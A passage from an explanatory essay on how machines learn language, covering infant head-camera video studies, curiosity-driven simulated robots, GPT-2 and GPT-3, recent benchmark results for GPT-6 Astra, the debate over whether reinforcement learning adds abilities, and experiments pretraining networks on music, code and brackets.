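People often talk to children about things the child isn't looking at. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Meta and several universities, measured how often the words match what is in view. It then tested whether vision-language models, which learn from images or video together with words, could learn from video in which the two mostly don't match. The main source was BabyView, 863 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, which covers far more families than the CVCL footage.

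The measure uses CLIP, an existing model trained on pictures and captions from the web, which can score how well any sentence fits any picture. The researchers used CLIP to score each utterance with the frame that went with it, then randomly shuffled the utterances among the frames and scored the new pairs. If the families were talking about what the child could see, the real pairs should score higher than the shuffled ones.

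The alignment score is the difference between these two sets of results. If P is the distribution of scores for the real pairs, Q is the distribution for the shuffled pairs, and M is the average of the two, the score is

A = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is the measure of difference that also appears in the cross-entropy formula. A is 0 if shuffling makes no difference, and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap at all. To get a feel for the scale, suppose that CLIP could only rate a pair as good or bad. If it called 99% of the real pairs good and 1% of the shuffled ones, A would be about 0.92. If it called 56% of the real pairs good and 44% of the shuffled ones, A would be about 0.01.

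The infant video scored 0.012 and the captions 0.916. Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement with Perception Encoder, a newer model that also handles video:

| Source | Average utterance (words) | Alignment (CLIP) | Alignment (Perception Encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant head cameras (BabyView) | 5 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| Adult wearable cameras (Ego4D) | 4 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Instructional videos (HowTo) | 13 | 0.193 | 0.418 |
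| Pictures with captions (COCO-MC) | 10 | 0.916 | 0.969 |

These numbers depend on which model does the scoring. Measured alignment in the infant video was about five times as high with Perception Encoder as with CLIP. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so it may not recognise a cup that fills half the frame and is out of focus, or connect a remark like "careful, it's hot" with the soup in front of the child. Some of the apparent mismatch is probably due to these limitations, but the gap between infant video and captions is so large with both models that they are unlikely to explain all of it.

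The researchers then trained two kinds of vision-language model on each of the four sources, with roughly similar numbers of frames and utterances. One was a contrastive model, which learns in broadly the same way as CVCL, and the other was LLaVA, which produces text in response to a picture. Their test, Machine-DevBench, has more than 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, all using words from the model's own training data. Both kinds of model performed almost as well as standard CLIP when they learned from captions, but stayed near chance when they learned from the infant or adult wearable cameras.

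Simple statistics help to explain why. If a ball is in view 10% of the time in general, but 60% of the time when someone says "ball", a learner needs only a handful of examples to notice the connection. If the ball is in view only 12% of the time when someone says "ball", the learner needs far more. The random variation over n examples is about 0.3/√n, so it takes around 900 examples before a difference of two percentage points is twice as large as the variation. The network also has to find this difference among thousands of other words and objects. It could do that for a few very common words, but hardly for words that come up a few dozen times.

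Lin and colleagues conclude that the main cause is poor alignment, more than the design of the network or the amount of data alone. Keeping the amounts of data similar was a sensible way to test this, and two quite different designs failed in the same way, which is fairly persuasive. But captioned pictures are also easier to learn from than infant video for other reasons. They are usually sharp and well framed, they come from many more places, and their captions are twice as long as what people say to babies. These differences probably account for some of the gap.

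The finding also looks at odds with CVCL, which learned something from the same kind of video, but the tests were very different. CVCL got its better score on frames from the one home it had learned from, where the same cats and crib appear repeatedly. Machine-DevBench deliberately includes rarer words and both realistic and cartoon pictures. It is closer to CVCL's other test, on new pictures, where CVCL was not far above chance either.

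The result doesn't prove that children can't learn words from what they see. LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the whole of BabyView comes to about 5% of that, divided between many children. More video would help to average out the mismatches. Unlike a network trained on recordings, children can also follow a parent's gaze, point at things to find out what they are called, and remember the dog from this morning when someone mentions it at dinner.

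The researchers have turned the problem into a public competition, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge. Entrants may train only on BabyView and can't use any network already trained on other data, so their models must learn both sight and language from scratch. A strong result under these rules would suggest that better methods matter more than larger datasets.

DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish report that draws on a WIRED story, gives a broader interpretation from Michael Frank, a Stanford cognitive scientist who worked on the project. He thinks the results show that language data alone isn't enough for human-like learning. That may well be true, but this experiment is odd evidence for it, because the models that failed had pictures as well as words. If anything, it shows that adding what a child sees to the words the child hears doesn't help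 much with current methods. LeCun, who wants machines to learn mainly from video, would say the method is at fault, since neither kind of model learns by predicting what will happen next in a scene. The report also mentions more recent work by Frank's group with a different kind of model, which does better on the same footage at learning about causes and at connecting what it sees over time.

### Learning commands by acting

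A robot that acts on a command can test whether the words fit the situation instead of guessing. Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology used this in a study published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, they put virtual robots in a world of coloured shapes and gave them commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Some robots got a reward only for carrying out the command correctly. Others got an extra curiosity reward for running into something that didn't fit their picture of the world.

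According to Digital Trends, the curious robots did much better than the others and learned what the commands meant in about half the time.

This is probably because an untrained robot almost never carries out a command by accident, so a reward for success alone teaches it little, which is Turing's old problem. The robot gets a curiosity reward much more often, and its own network can compute that reward.

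Digital Trends describes the network as one that tries to be accurate while changing its beliefs as little as possible. Networks of this general type usually learn by reducing a quantity like this:

error = D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs) − log₂ p(what the robot senses, given the new beliefs)

The first term is the cost of changing its beliefs, and the second is the cost of failing to account for what it senses. A reward for curiosity can then be a multiple of the first term, added to the reward for the task:

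total reward = task reward + η · D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

where η sets how much curiosity counts. So the robot learns in a way that keeps D small, but it also gets a reward for finding situations in which D is large. Suppose it expects a tall dumbbell to slide when pushed, and the dumbbell falls over instead. Its beliefs change a lot and it earns a reward, although nobody asked it to knock anything over. By the twentieth time it expects the fall, D is close to zero, and it earns more by trying something else.

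About halfway through training, the curious robots started knocking things over and trying actions that nobody had requested. The researchers had written a reward for surprising events, and knocking objects over is an obvious way to earn it. Digital Trends calls the behavior play and says that nobody programmed it, which is true only in the sense that nobody wrote a routine for knocking things over. The play was useful because a robot that already knows how dumbbells move has less to learn when a command mentions one.

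For general intelligence, it matters more whether the robots could follow commands that nobody had taught them. Suppose six actions, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. If researchers teach a robot 60 of them and it can also carry out the other 120, it must have learned what each word contributes. In an earlier preprint of the work, Theodore Tinker and his colleagues reported that their robots generalised to untaught combinations, and did so much better when there were more words to combine. The robots at first learned only particular commands by rote, and later learned to recombine the words.

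It makes sense that a larger vocabulary would help. In the example with 60 commands, each colour appears in about ten and each shape in about twelve, so the robot sees "magenta" with many different actions and shapes and can work out what those commands have in common. With two actions, two colours and two shapes, there are only eight commands, and a robot that learns three of them has very few examples to compare.

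The robots' mistakes also suggest that they had formed general rules. Children learning English often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" once they have picked up the rule for the past tense, and later go back to "went". The robots showed a similar dip, getting some cases right, then wrong, then right again. A system that only stored answers should not get worse at cases it had already learned, but a system that had formed general rules could if it applied them too widely.

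This is real generalisation, of the kind that Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks failed to show on SCAN. But it is limited to new combinations of familiar words for familiar actions. It doesn't show that a robot could learn a new word faster because it already knew the others, or that it could use words to learn a different kind of task. The researchers also designed the world so that every command was about something the robot could act on, whereas a child hears a lot of talk about things they can't act on, such as money or plans for next week.

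### Whether the skills carried over

The EgoBabyVLM Challenge is the only one of these projects with a built-in test of whether learning one thing helps with another. Entrants train one network on text alone and another on the same text together with video, then compare the two on language. They do the same for vision. One of the language tests, Visual Property Swap, checks whether a network trained on video as well as text is more accurate about how things look. Lin and colleagues note that researchers in psychology and machine learning commonly assume that training on words and pictures together improves language and vision individually. The competition penalizes an entry if the combined training makes a network worse at either.

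The Princeton models had no way to show anything like this, because they could anticipate the sounds of thousands of words but couldn't point to a cup or do what someone asked. Raviv and colleagues hope to extend them to grammar and to add sight and, eventually, a body that can act. Each of these would require a new part or a new training task, much as ANNABELL's successors needed new ways of storing knowledge before they could control a robot.

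CVCL could connect a word with a picture but couldn't answer a question about it. It processed single frames, so it couldn't learn what "fall" or "again" means from how a scene changes. Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in the DonanımHaber report that current models are good at finding patterns but don't develop common sense, or an understanding of people and physical objects, the way a baby does.

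The networks trained on BabyView could barely do the task they were trained for, so they had no skill to carry over. Those trained on captions did well on pictures, but that doesn't guarantee they would do well in everyday life. Lin and colleagues cite WearVQA, a test using pictures from wearable cameras, on which vision-language models answered only 24% to 52% of questions correctly.

The Okinawa robots went furthest in using words to do something, but only in a small simulated world with a short list of actions. They learned, for example, to push a magenta dumbbell to the left. Their training did not prepare them to follow an explanation or find a cup in a real kitchen.

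## Language learning at the largest scale

The small systems mostly did only the tasks their researchers had trained them on. In 2019 and 2020, however, OpenAI found that large language models trained only to predict text could also translate, summarise and answer questions. The best current models solve research-level mathematics problems and games they have never seen before. But their developers also train them on pictures, computer code and problems with checkable answers, so it is hard to tell how much of this ability comes from learning language.

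### GPT-2 and the tasks in ordinary web pages

Before GPT-2, developers usually built a separate system for each language task. For question answering, they collected thousands of questions with answers and trained a network on them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) describes a different approach. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the text of millions of web pages, then tested it on several tasks without further training.

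One of the tests, CoQA, consists of passages with questions about them. GPT-2 received a passage and its questions as plain text, and whatever it wrote next counted as its answer. It scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, that matched or beat three of the four systems in the comparison, although GPT-2 used none of the test's roughly 127,000 training examples.

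GPT-2's training text, which came from the web, included some examples of translation and summarising. Many web pages quote a sentence in French and then translate it, and many forum posts end with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a short summary. A network can't predict what follows "TL;DR" very well without learning something about summarising. OpenAI's researchers got GPT-2 to produce summaries by adding "TL;DR" to the end of a news article. On the usual measure, the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

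The researchers also trained smaller versions on the same web pages. Larger networks generally did better at reading comprehension, translation, summarising and answering factual questions. This fits the earlier argument that small networks have little capacity to spare for rarer patterns.

GPT-2 was good evidence that a model learning to predict text also learns other skills. But all of these skills are things people do with text, so it gave little evidence about abilities outside language.

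### GPT-3 and learning from a few examples

GPT-3 learned in the same way but was much larger, with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its weights for every token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

Suppose a shop wants to sort its mail, and someone types these lines:

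- The kettle arrived cracked: zib
- I love the new lamp: mor
- The toaster caught fire: zib
- These plates are beautiful:

The labels are made up, so the model can't have learned them from the web. It has to infer from the first three lines that "zib" goes with complaints and "mor" with praise. If it does, it will give "mor" a high probability as the next piece of text, completing the task just by predicting text.

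Training on prediction produces this ability because documents are full of lists, tables and exercises in which each line follows the pattern of the lines before it. A network that picks up the pattern early makes smaller errors on the rest of the list, so training favours networks that can learn from the text they are given. OpenAI did not have to design lessons in how to learn, which took up most of Mikolov and colleagues' plan.

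Given a few examples of a new task in its prompt, GPT-3 sometimes did about as well as systems trained specifically for that task. A year earlier, BERT had needed about 40,000 examples to do well on a new task. GPT-3 still struggled on some tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also warns that training on so much of the web causes problems for testing, mainly because the model may already have seen the questions.

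It is less clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples. In the shop's case, GPT-3 could already tell a complaint from a compliment and only had to learn which label went with each. Examples may often work this way, showing the model which of its existing abilities to use. That is useful, but a smaller achievement than learning an unfamiliar skill from four lines of text.

### What the best systems can do now

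ARC Prize, a foundation, runs a series of tests that grew out of François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things and watching what changes. People can solve all the games, but when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

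In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

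ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning it does before each answer:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter at the "none" effort setting than without it at maximum effort. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once the software kept its reasoning. Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's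 official score of 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. That is reasonable, but the adapter is probably the better choice for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

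The games also measure how quickly a player learns. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. But Chollet's measure of intelligence also counts prior knowledge, and Astra had far more preparation than any human player. A run through the test also cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted.

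Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it planned a series of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers stand for coloured mechanisms and their lengths. Astra had learned language and was using a kind of writing to keep track of a world that nobody had described to it. This seems to support the view that language is a means of learning other things, but the notes could just record what the network had worked out in some other way.

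The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and felt vindicated that Astra builds them. But he said that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and that he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize similarly doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

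Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% in September 2026. The last score isn't exactly comparable with the others, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), but those changes can explain only a small part of the rise.

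OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which raises the suspicion that its models trained on them. If they had, they should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch withholds. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 55% of the others, so its scores show no sign of such training. Epoch also lets models look up papers while they work, and on one problem GPT-5.4 found a shortcut in a 2011 preprint. This is a small example of what Mikolov and colleagues wanted, a machine that could learn from what people have written.

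OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) mostly reports results on professional work such as spreadsheets and legal documents. On a test of long assignments, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

### What they still do badly

The same models are much worse at handling physical objects. On 25 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models could steer the robot round packages in a warehouse, and Astra could play a toy piano. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts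 at loading a dishwasher, they put five dishes in the rack in total.

The main problem was grasping. The models that got a box onto a shelf did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms, without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, the models were told that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. All of them could surely have explained what "fragile" means, but that explanation doesn't specify how hard a robot should squeeze. One would expect this sort of gap if, as Lupyan and colleagues hold, language gives a learner the world as people talk about it.

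These failures may not last. GPT-6 Astra, less than three months older, scored only 46 on the same test. The software between the model and the robot also matters. In another experiment, Astra used real robot arms to try to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with better ones. Systems built for robots can already do well at narrower jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

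Models are also weak at some kinds of visual reasoning, or were until recently. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models included small ones that anyone can download and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They did fairly well at vocabulary, understanding sentences and mathematics, but badly at finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. All of them were close to chance on mental rotation, which requires telling a turned copy of a shape from its mirror image.

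The children and the models often found different things hard. The models were good at what books explain, but they struggled with tasks that people do just by looking. In mathematics, they had the most trouble counting things in a picture, while the children had trouble with multiplication and fractions.

The pattern puzzle results are a problem for Lupyan and colleagues, who expect language to help with analogy, because solving the puzzles requires noticing a relation between shapes. But a model that can't see the shapes properly will fail however well it reasons about relations. Tan and colleagues attribute some of the differences to known weaknesses in how these models handle space. They also note that purpose-built networks can do mental rotation very well, so the task isn't beyond machines in general. They tested models that predate the GPT-6 generation, so the results can't show how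 Astra would do.

### How much of this comes from language?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting text and nothing else. Even their text wasn't purely ordinary language, because the web contains computer code, tables and worked sums. Later models have had a good deal more:

- more code and mathematics in pre-training,
- pictures, and often sound and video,
- worked examples of how to follow instructions,
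- reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check,
- software that runs code for them, searches the web and stores their notes.

OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Any one of these alone is unlikely to account for all of those abilities.

There is some reason to think that prediction still matters a lot. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress. A base model is a network that has finished pre-training but has had no later training. Perplexity is another way to express the average error L, in bits per token:

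perplexity = 2^L

An average error of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, which means the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If perplexity keeps falling while abilities improve, the two are probably connected, but companies have also improved the rest of their training over the same years, so perplexity would have fallen as abilities improved even without a connection.

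### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The dispute about reinforcement learning is the best-studied part of this question. Some researchers think it teaches a model new ways to reason, much as AlphaZero discovered chess strategies by playing. Others think it mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. If the second view is right, a model's reasoning comes mostly from pre-training, much of which is learning from text.

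In a common method called GRPO, training on a mathematics problem goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the average reward from each. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
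4. Training shifts the weights to make solutions with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the method can work only with solutions that the model already produces sometimes. This is the main reason to suspect that the method adds nothing new.

To test this, researchers need to know what the base model can do at its best as well as on average. They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k tries is right. If each try at a problem has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, then

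pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, it fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so its pass@100 is about 87%. A model that will probably fail a problem on one try may therefore be likely to solve it at least once in 100 tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested several open models with up to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the models without it overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 tries.

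An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model is much more reliable on problem A but has lost the approach that occasionally worked on problem B. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, average success on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

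A right answer can also be a lucky guess, and more tries give a model more chances to make one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one test, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

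They also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. On two competition problems, those solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the ones it was most likely to write. This points to the same conclusion, but the check covered only two problems.

One kind of training, distillation, did raise the limit. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better than its base model for every number of tries. This matters to the wider argument because distillation is learning from text. A small network became able to solve new problems by learning to predict what a better reasoner had written, much as Lupyan and colleagues suggest that learners benefit from what earlier generations worked out, although this kind of learning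 depends on a person or another model having worked out the solutions first.

On the other side, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if it comes with a curriculum. The order of the problems might matter because the model needs some successes to learn from. If it solves a hard problem once in 100,000 tries, a group of eight solutions will almost never contain a right one. If practice on easier problems first raises its chance to 2%, about 15% of the groups will contain a success, and learning can begin. This may also explain why a curriculum could help here but did little for most BabyLM teams, whose networks learned by prediction and got plenty of corrections even from hard text.

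Researchers at Nvidia had reported a similar conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on more varied problems, and found tasks that the trained model solved but the base model failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues had limited their claim to current methods, and suggested that more training or more interaction with an environment might change the result.

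Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. One could say that training only drew out an ability the model already had, since it could already do every step. But a person who became reliable at the parts of driving they could sometimes do would have learned to drive. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough tries, but their evidence is stronger than that because the base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 tries.

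People who use a model also care more about its reliability than about its best try out of a hundred. One test in OpenAI's November figures counts a question only if the model gets it right on all five attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 62.5% of the questions. A model that had a 90% chance of getting each question right on each attempt would do this for only 59%. By this standard, reinforcement learning is very valuable even if it adds nothing new.

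The formula for pass@k is also too optimistic when applied to a whole test, because a model can't solve some problems at all. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath. Each extra run solved fewer new problems, and the share solved at least once seemed to be levelling off below 50%. Together, all the runs of every model Epoch had tried solved 57% of the problems. If the models had had at least a small chance of solving every problem, more runs would have kept raising these figures.

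Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, so the limits of 2025 were not permanent. Its training must have given it an ability that GPT-5 lacked, beyond making it more reliable at what GPT-5 could already do. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because the improvement could have come from a better base model, more reinforcement learning, or both.

The evidence so far suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning on small models mostly bring out abilities the models already have, and that longer or better organised training can sometimes add new ones. These systems had to learn language first, because an untrained network would almost never earn a reward. Language learning therefore looks like a stepping stone in the sense that it makes the next kind of training possible.

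### What finished systems can't show about causes

Some of these results do identify a cause, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. ARC Prize ran the same Astra, with the same weights, in two harnesses, so the harness must have caused the difference in its scores. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and its smaller versions on the same web pages, so the differences between them are due to size. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning.

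Astra differs from GPT-3 in nearly every way, so its success can't show which differences mattered. Its developers used different data, added pictures and rewards, and probably changed the design of the network. Astra's success can show that a system which learned language, among other things, became widely capable, but not that language was the reason. Marcus complains that so little is known about how Astra works. Tan and colleagues had a similar difficulty with vision-language models because, as far as they know, no developer of a prominent one has released copies from different stages of training. Such copies would let researchers see when each ability appears.

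The failures are just as hard to interpret. When a model can't load a dishwasher, the cause could be that text doesn't teach grasping, that the network had too little practice with robots, or that the control software is clumsy. The bottle experiment shows that changing only the control software can make a big difference.

Comparing networks trained with and without language, as Lupyan and colleagues propose, would show more. No company is known to have done this with a model anywhere near Astra's size, and building a system that nobody could talk to would be expensive. Researchers have made comparisons of this kind with smaller models by changing the training data.

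## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

The clearest way to find out what language contributes is to train similar networks on different data, so that only the data can explain any difference. Lupyan and colleagues predicted that networks without language would struggle with abstract thought, and they proposed a test of this. Nobody has run the whole test, but researchers have tried parts of it. Some have reused text-trained networks on problems without words, or trained networks on music, brackets or changing patterns before giving them text. Others have replaced text with speech or video.

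### From text to bits, images and proteins

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network trained on text could apply any of what it had learned to problems without words. They froze about 99.9% of the weights in OpenAI's GPT-2 and, for each new task, trained only the input and output layers and a few small settings in between. The parts that relate one token to another stayed frozen, so the network could compare two corners of a picture only through connections it had learned from text.

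The tasks included restoring missing bits in long strings, evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying handwritten digits and small photographs, and predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. The frozen network did about as well as transformers whose weights were all trained on the task. It got 98.0% of the digits right, compared with 99.1% for a fully trained network.

Lu and colleagues also froze networks trained on other data. On the photographs, an image-trained network scored 72.5%, compared with 68.2% for the text-trained network and 61.7% for one with random weights. On proteins, the text-trained network did best with 12.7%, compared with 9.3% for random weights and 7.5% for the image-trained network. They suggest that proteins resemble sentences, because both consist of separate units with something like a grammar. But on the digits, a network that had only practised restoring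 strings of bits scored 97.8%, almost the same as the text-trained one, so some of the benefit came from practice at relating tokens of any kind.

A few months later, *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that the comparison with full training depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the weights. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every task. On one of the image tasks, this was just below the rate at which full training broke down. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks and kept the best for each network. They also fixed a software fault that cut the lists short and dropped their closing brackets, making the long ones impossible to solve.

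Their results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Network | Nested lists | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mostly frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained, mostly frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained, then fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

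Full training beat freezing on every task, which contradicts Lu and colleagues' main claim. But when both were frozen, the text-trained network did better than one with random weights, so it had learned something useful outside language. When all the weights could change, starting from the text-trained weights made a large difference only on the last task, in which the network received each photograph as a row of 1,024 pixels. Training on text may have taught it to connect things that are far apart in a long sequence.

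This is real transfer from language to other tasks, but none of the tasks required much abstract thought.

### Music, code and brackets before text

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) tested whether a network can learn part of what it needs for language from data other than human language. They trained recurrent networks, an older design, on either 172 hours of classical piano music, written as symbols, or Java code with the comments removed. They then froze the main weights and let each network learn only a list of numbers for each Spanish word. To predict Spanish text, the network had to fit these words to what it had already learned from the music or code.

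They compared these networks with one trained on words drawn at random, each as often as it occurs in Spanish. That network had a perplexity of 493 on real Spanish, an average error of about 8.9 bits per word. The music-trained network reached 256, or 8.0 bits, and the code-trained one 139, or 7.1 bits. Training on music therefore reduced the average error by almost a bit per word, although the music data's 310 symbols look nothing like Spanish.

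To find out what the networks had learned, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky made artificial data from pairs of matching symbols. In one version the pairs nested inside each other, like a clause inside another clause, and the networks had a perplexity of 171 on Spanish. In the other version the pairs could cross, and the networks did just as well. This was surprising because a well-known theory holds that nesting is the core of the human ability to learn language. The networks seem to have benefited mostly from practice at linking one symbol to a later one.

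Papadimitriou and Jurafsky later used the same approach with transformers in *Injecting structural hints* (2023), testing them on English, Japanese and Basque. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) returns to music and suggests that it helps because a theme can recur long after it first appears, much as a verb may come long after its subject.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, worked out which artificial data helps a transformer most. Their best experiment went like this:

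1. A program writes long strings with 64 kinds of bracket. At each point it chooses at random whether to open a bracket or close one. Every bracket has to close eventually, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }.
2. A transformer with random weights learns to predict the next bracket. To know which brackets can close, it has to keep track of all those still open. This stage takes only 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens.
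3. The researchers keep the weights and train the network on ordinary web text.
4. They compare it with networks that started on random strings, on a separate batch of web text, or with no first stage.

This can help with English sentences such as "The keys that she left in the car are missing". To predict "are" instead of "is", the network has to keep track of "keys" and ignore "car". The subject works a bit like an open bracket that the verb closes.

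A network of a billion weights trained on brackets and then text reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens as one trained only on text reached after 1.63 billion, about a third fewer. Each bracket replaced about 17 tokens of text. The network trained on brackets first also scored higher overall on BLiMP, the grammar test from the BabyLM Challenge, but lower on some parts.

Several checks with a smaller network suggest that it had learned something specific from the brackets. Starting on random strings made the network worse at English, so the benefit didn't come from practice alone. Strings that had the same common triples of brackets, but no longer followed the rule, helped less than the real ones. The researchers also removed half of the network's attention heads (the parts that connect tokens), choosing the ones that mattered least for brackets. After training on English, the remaining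 half predicted English better than a random half did, so the network was probably still using what it had learned from the brackets. But past the best point, more bracket training made the network worse at English.

### Training on patterns that mean nothing

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. One rule turns a cell black if exactly one neighbour is black, which can produce a fractal of triangles. Three cells have 2³ = 8 possible colour patterns, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

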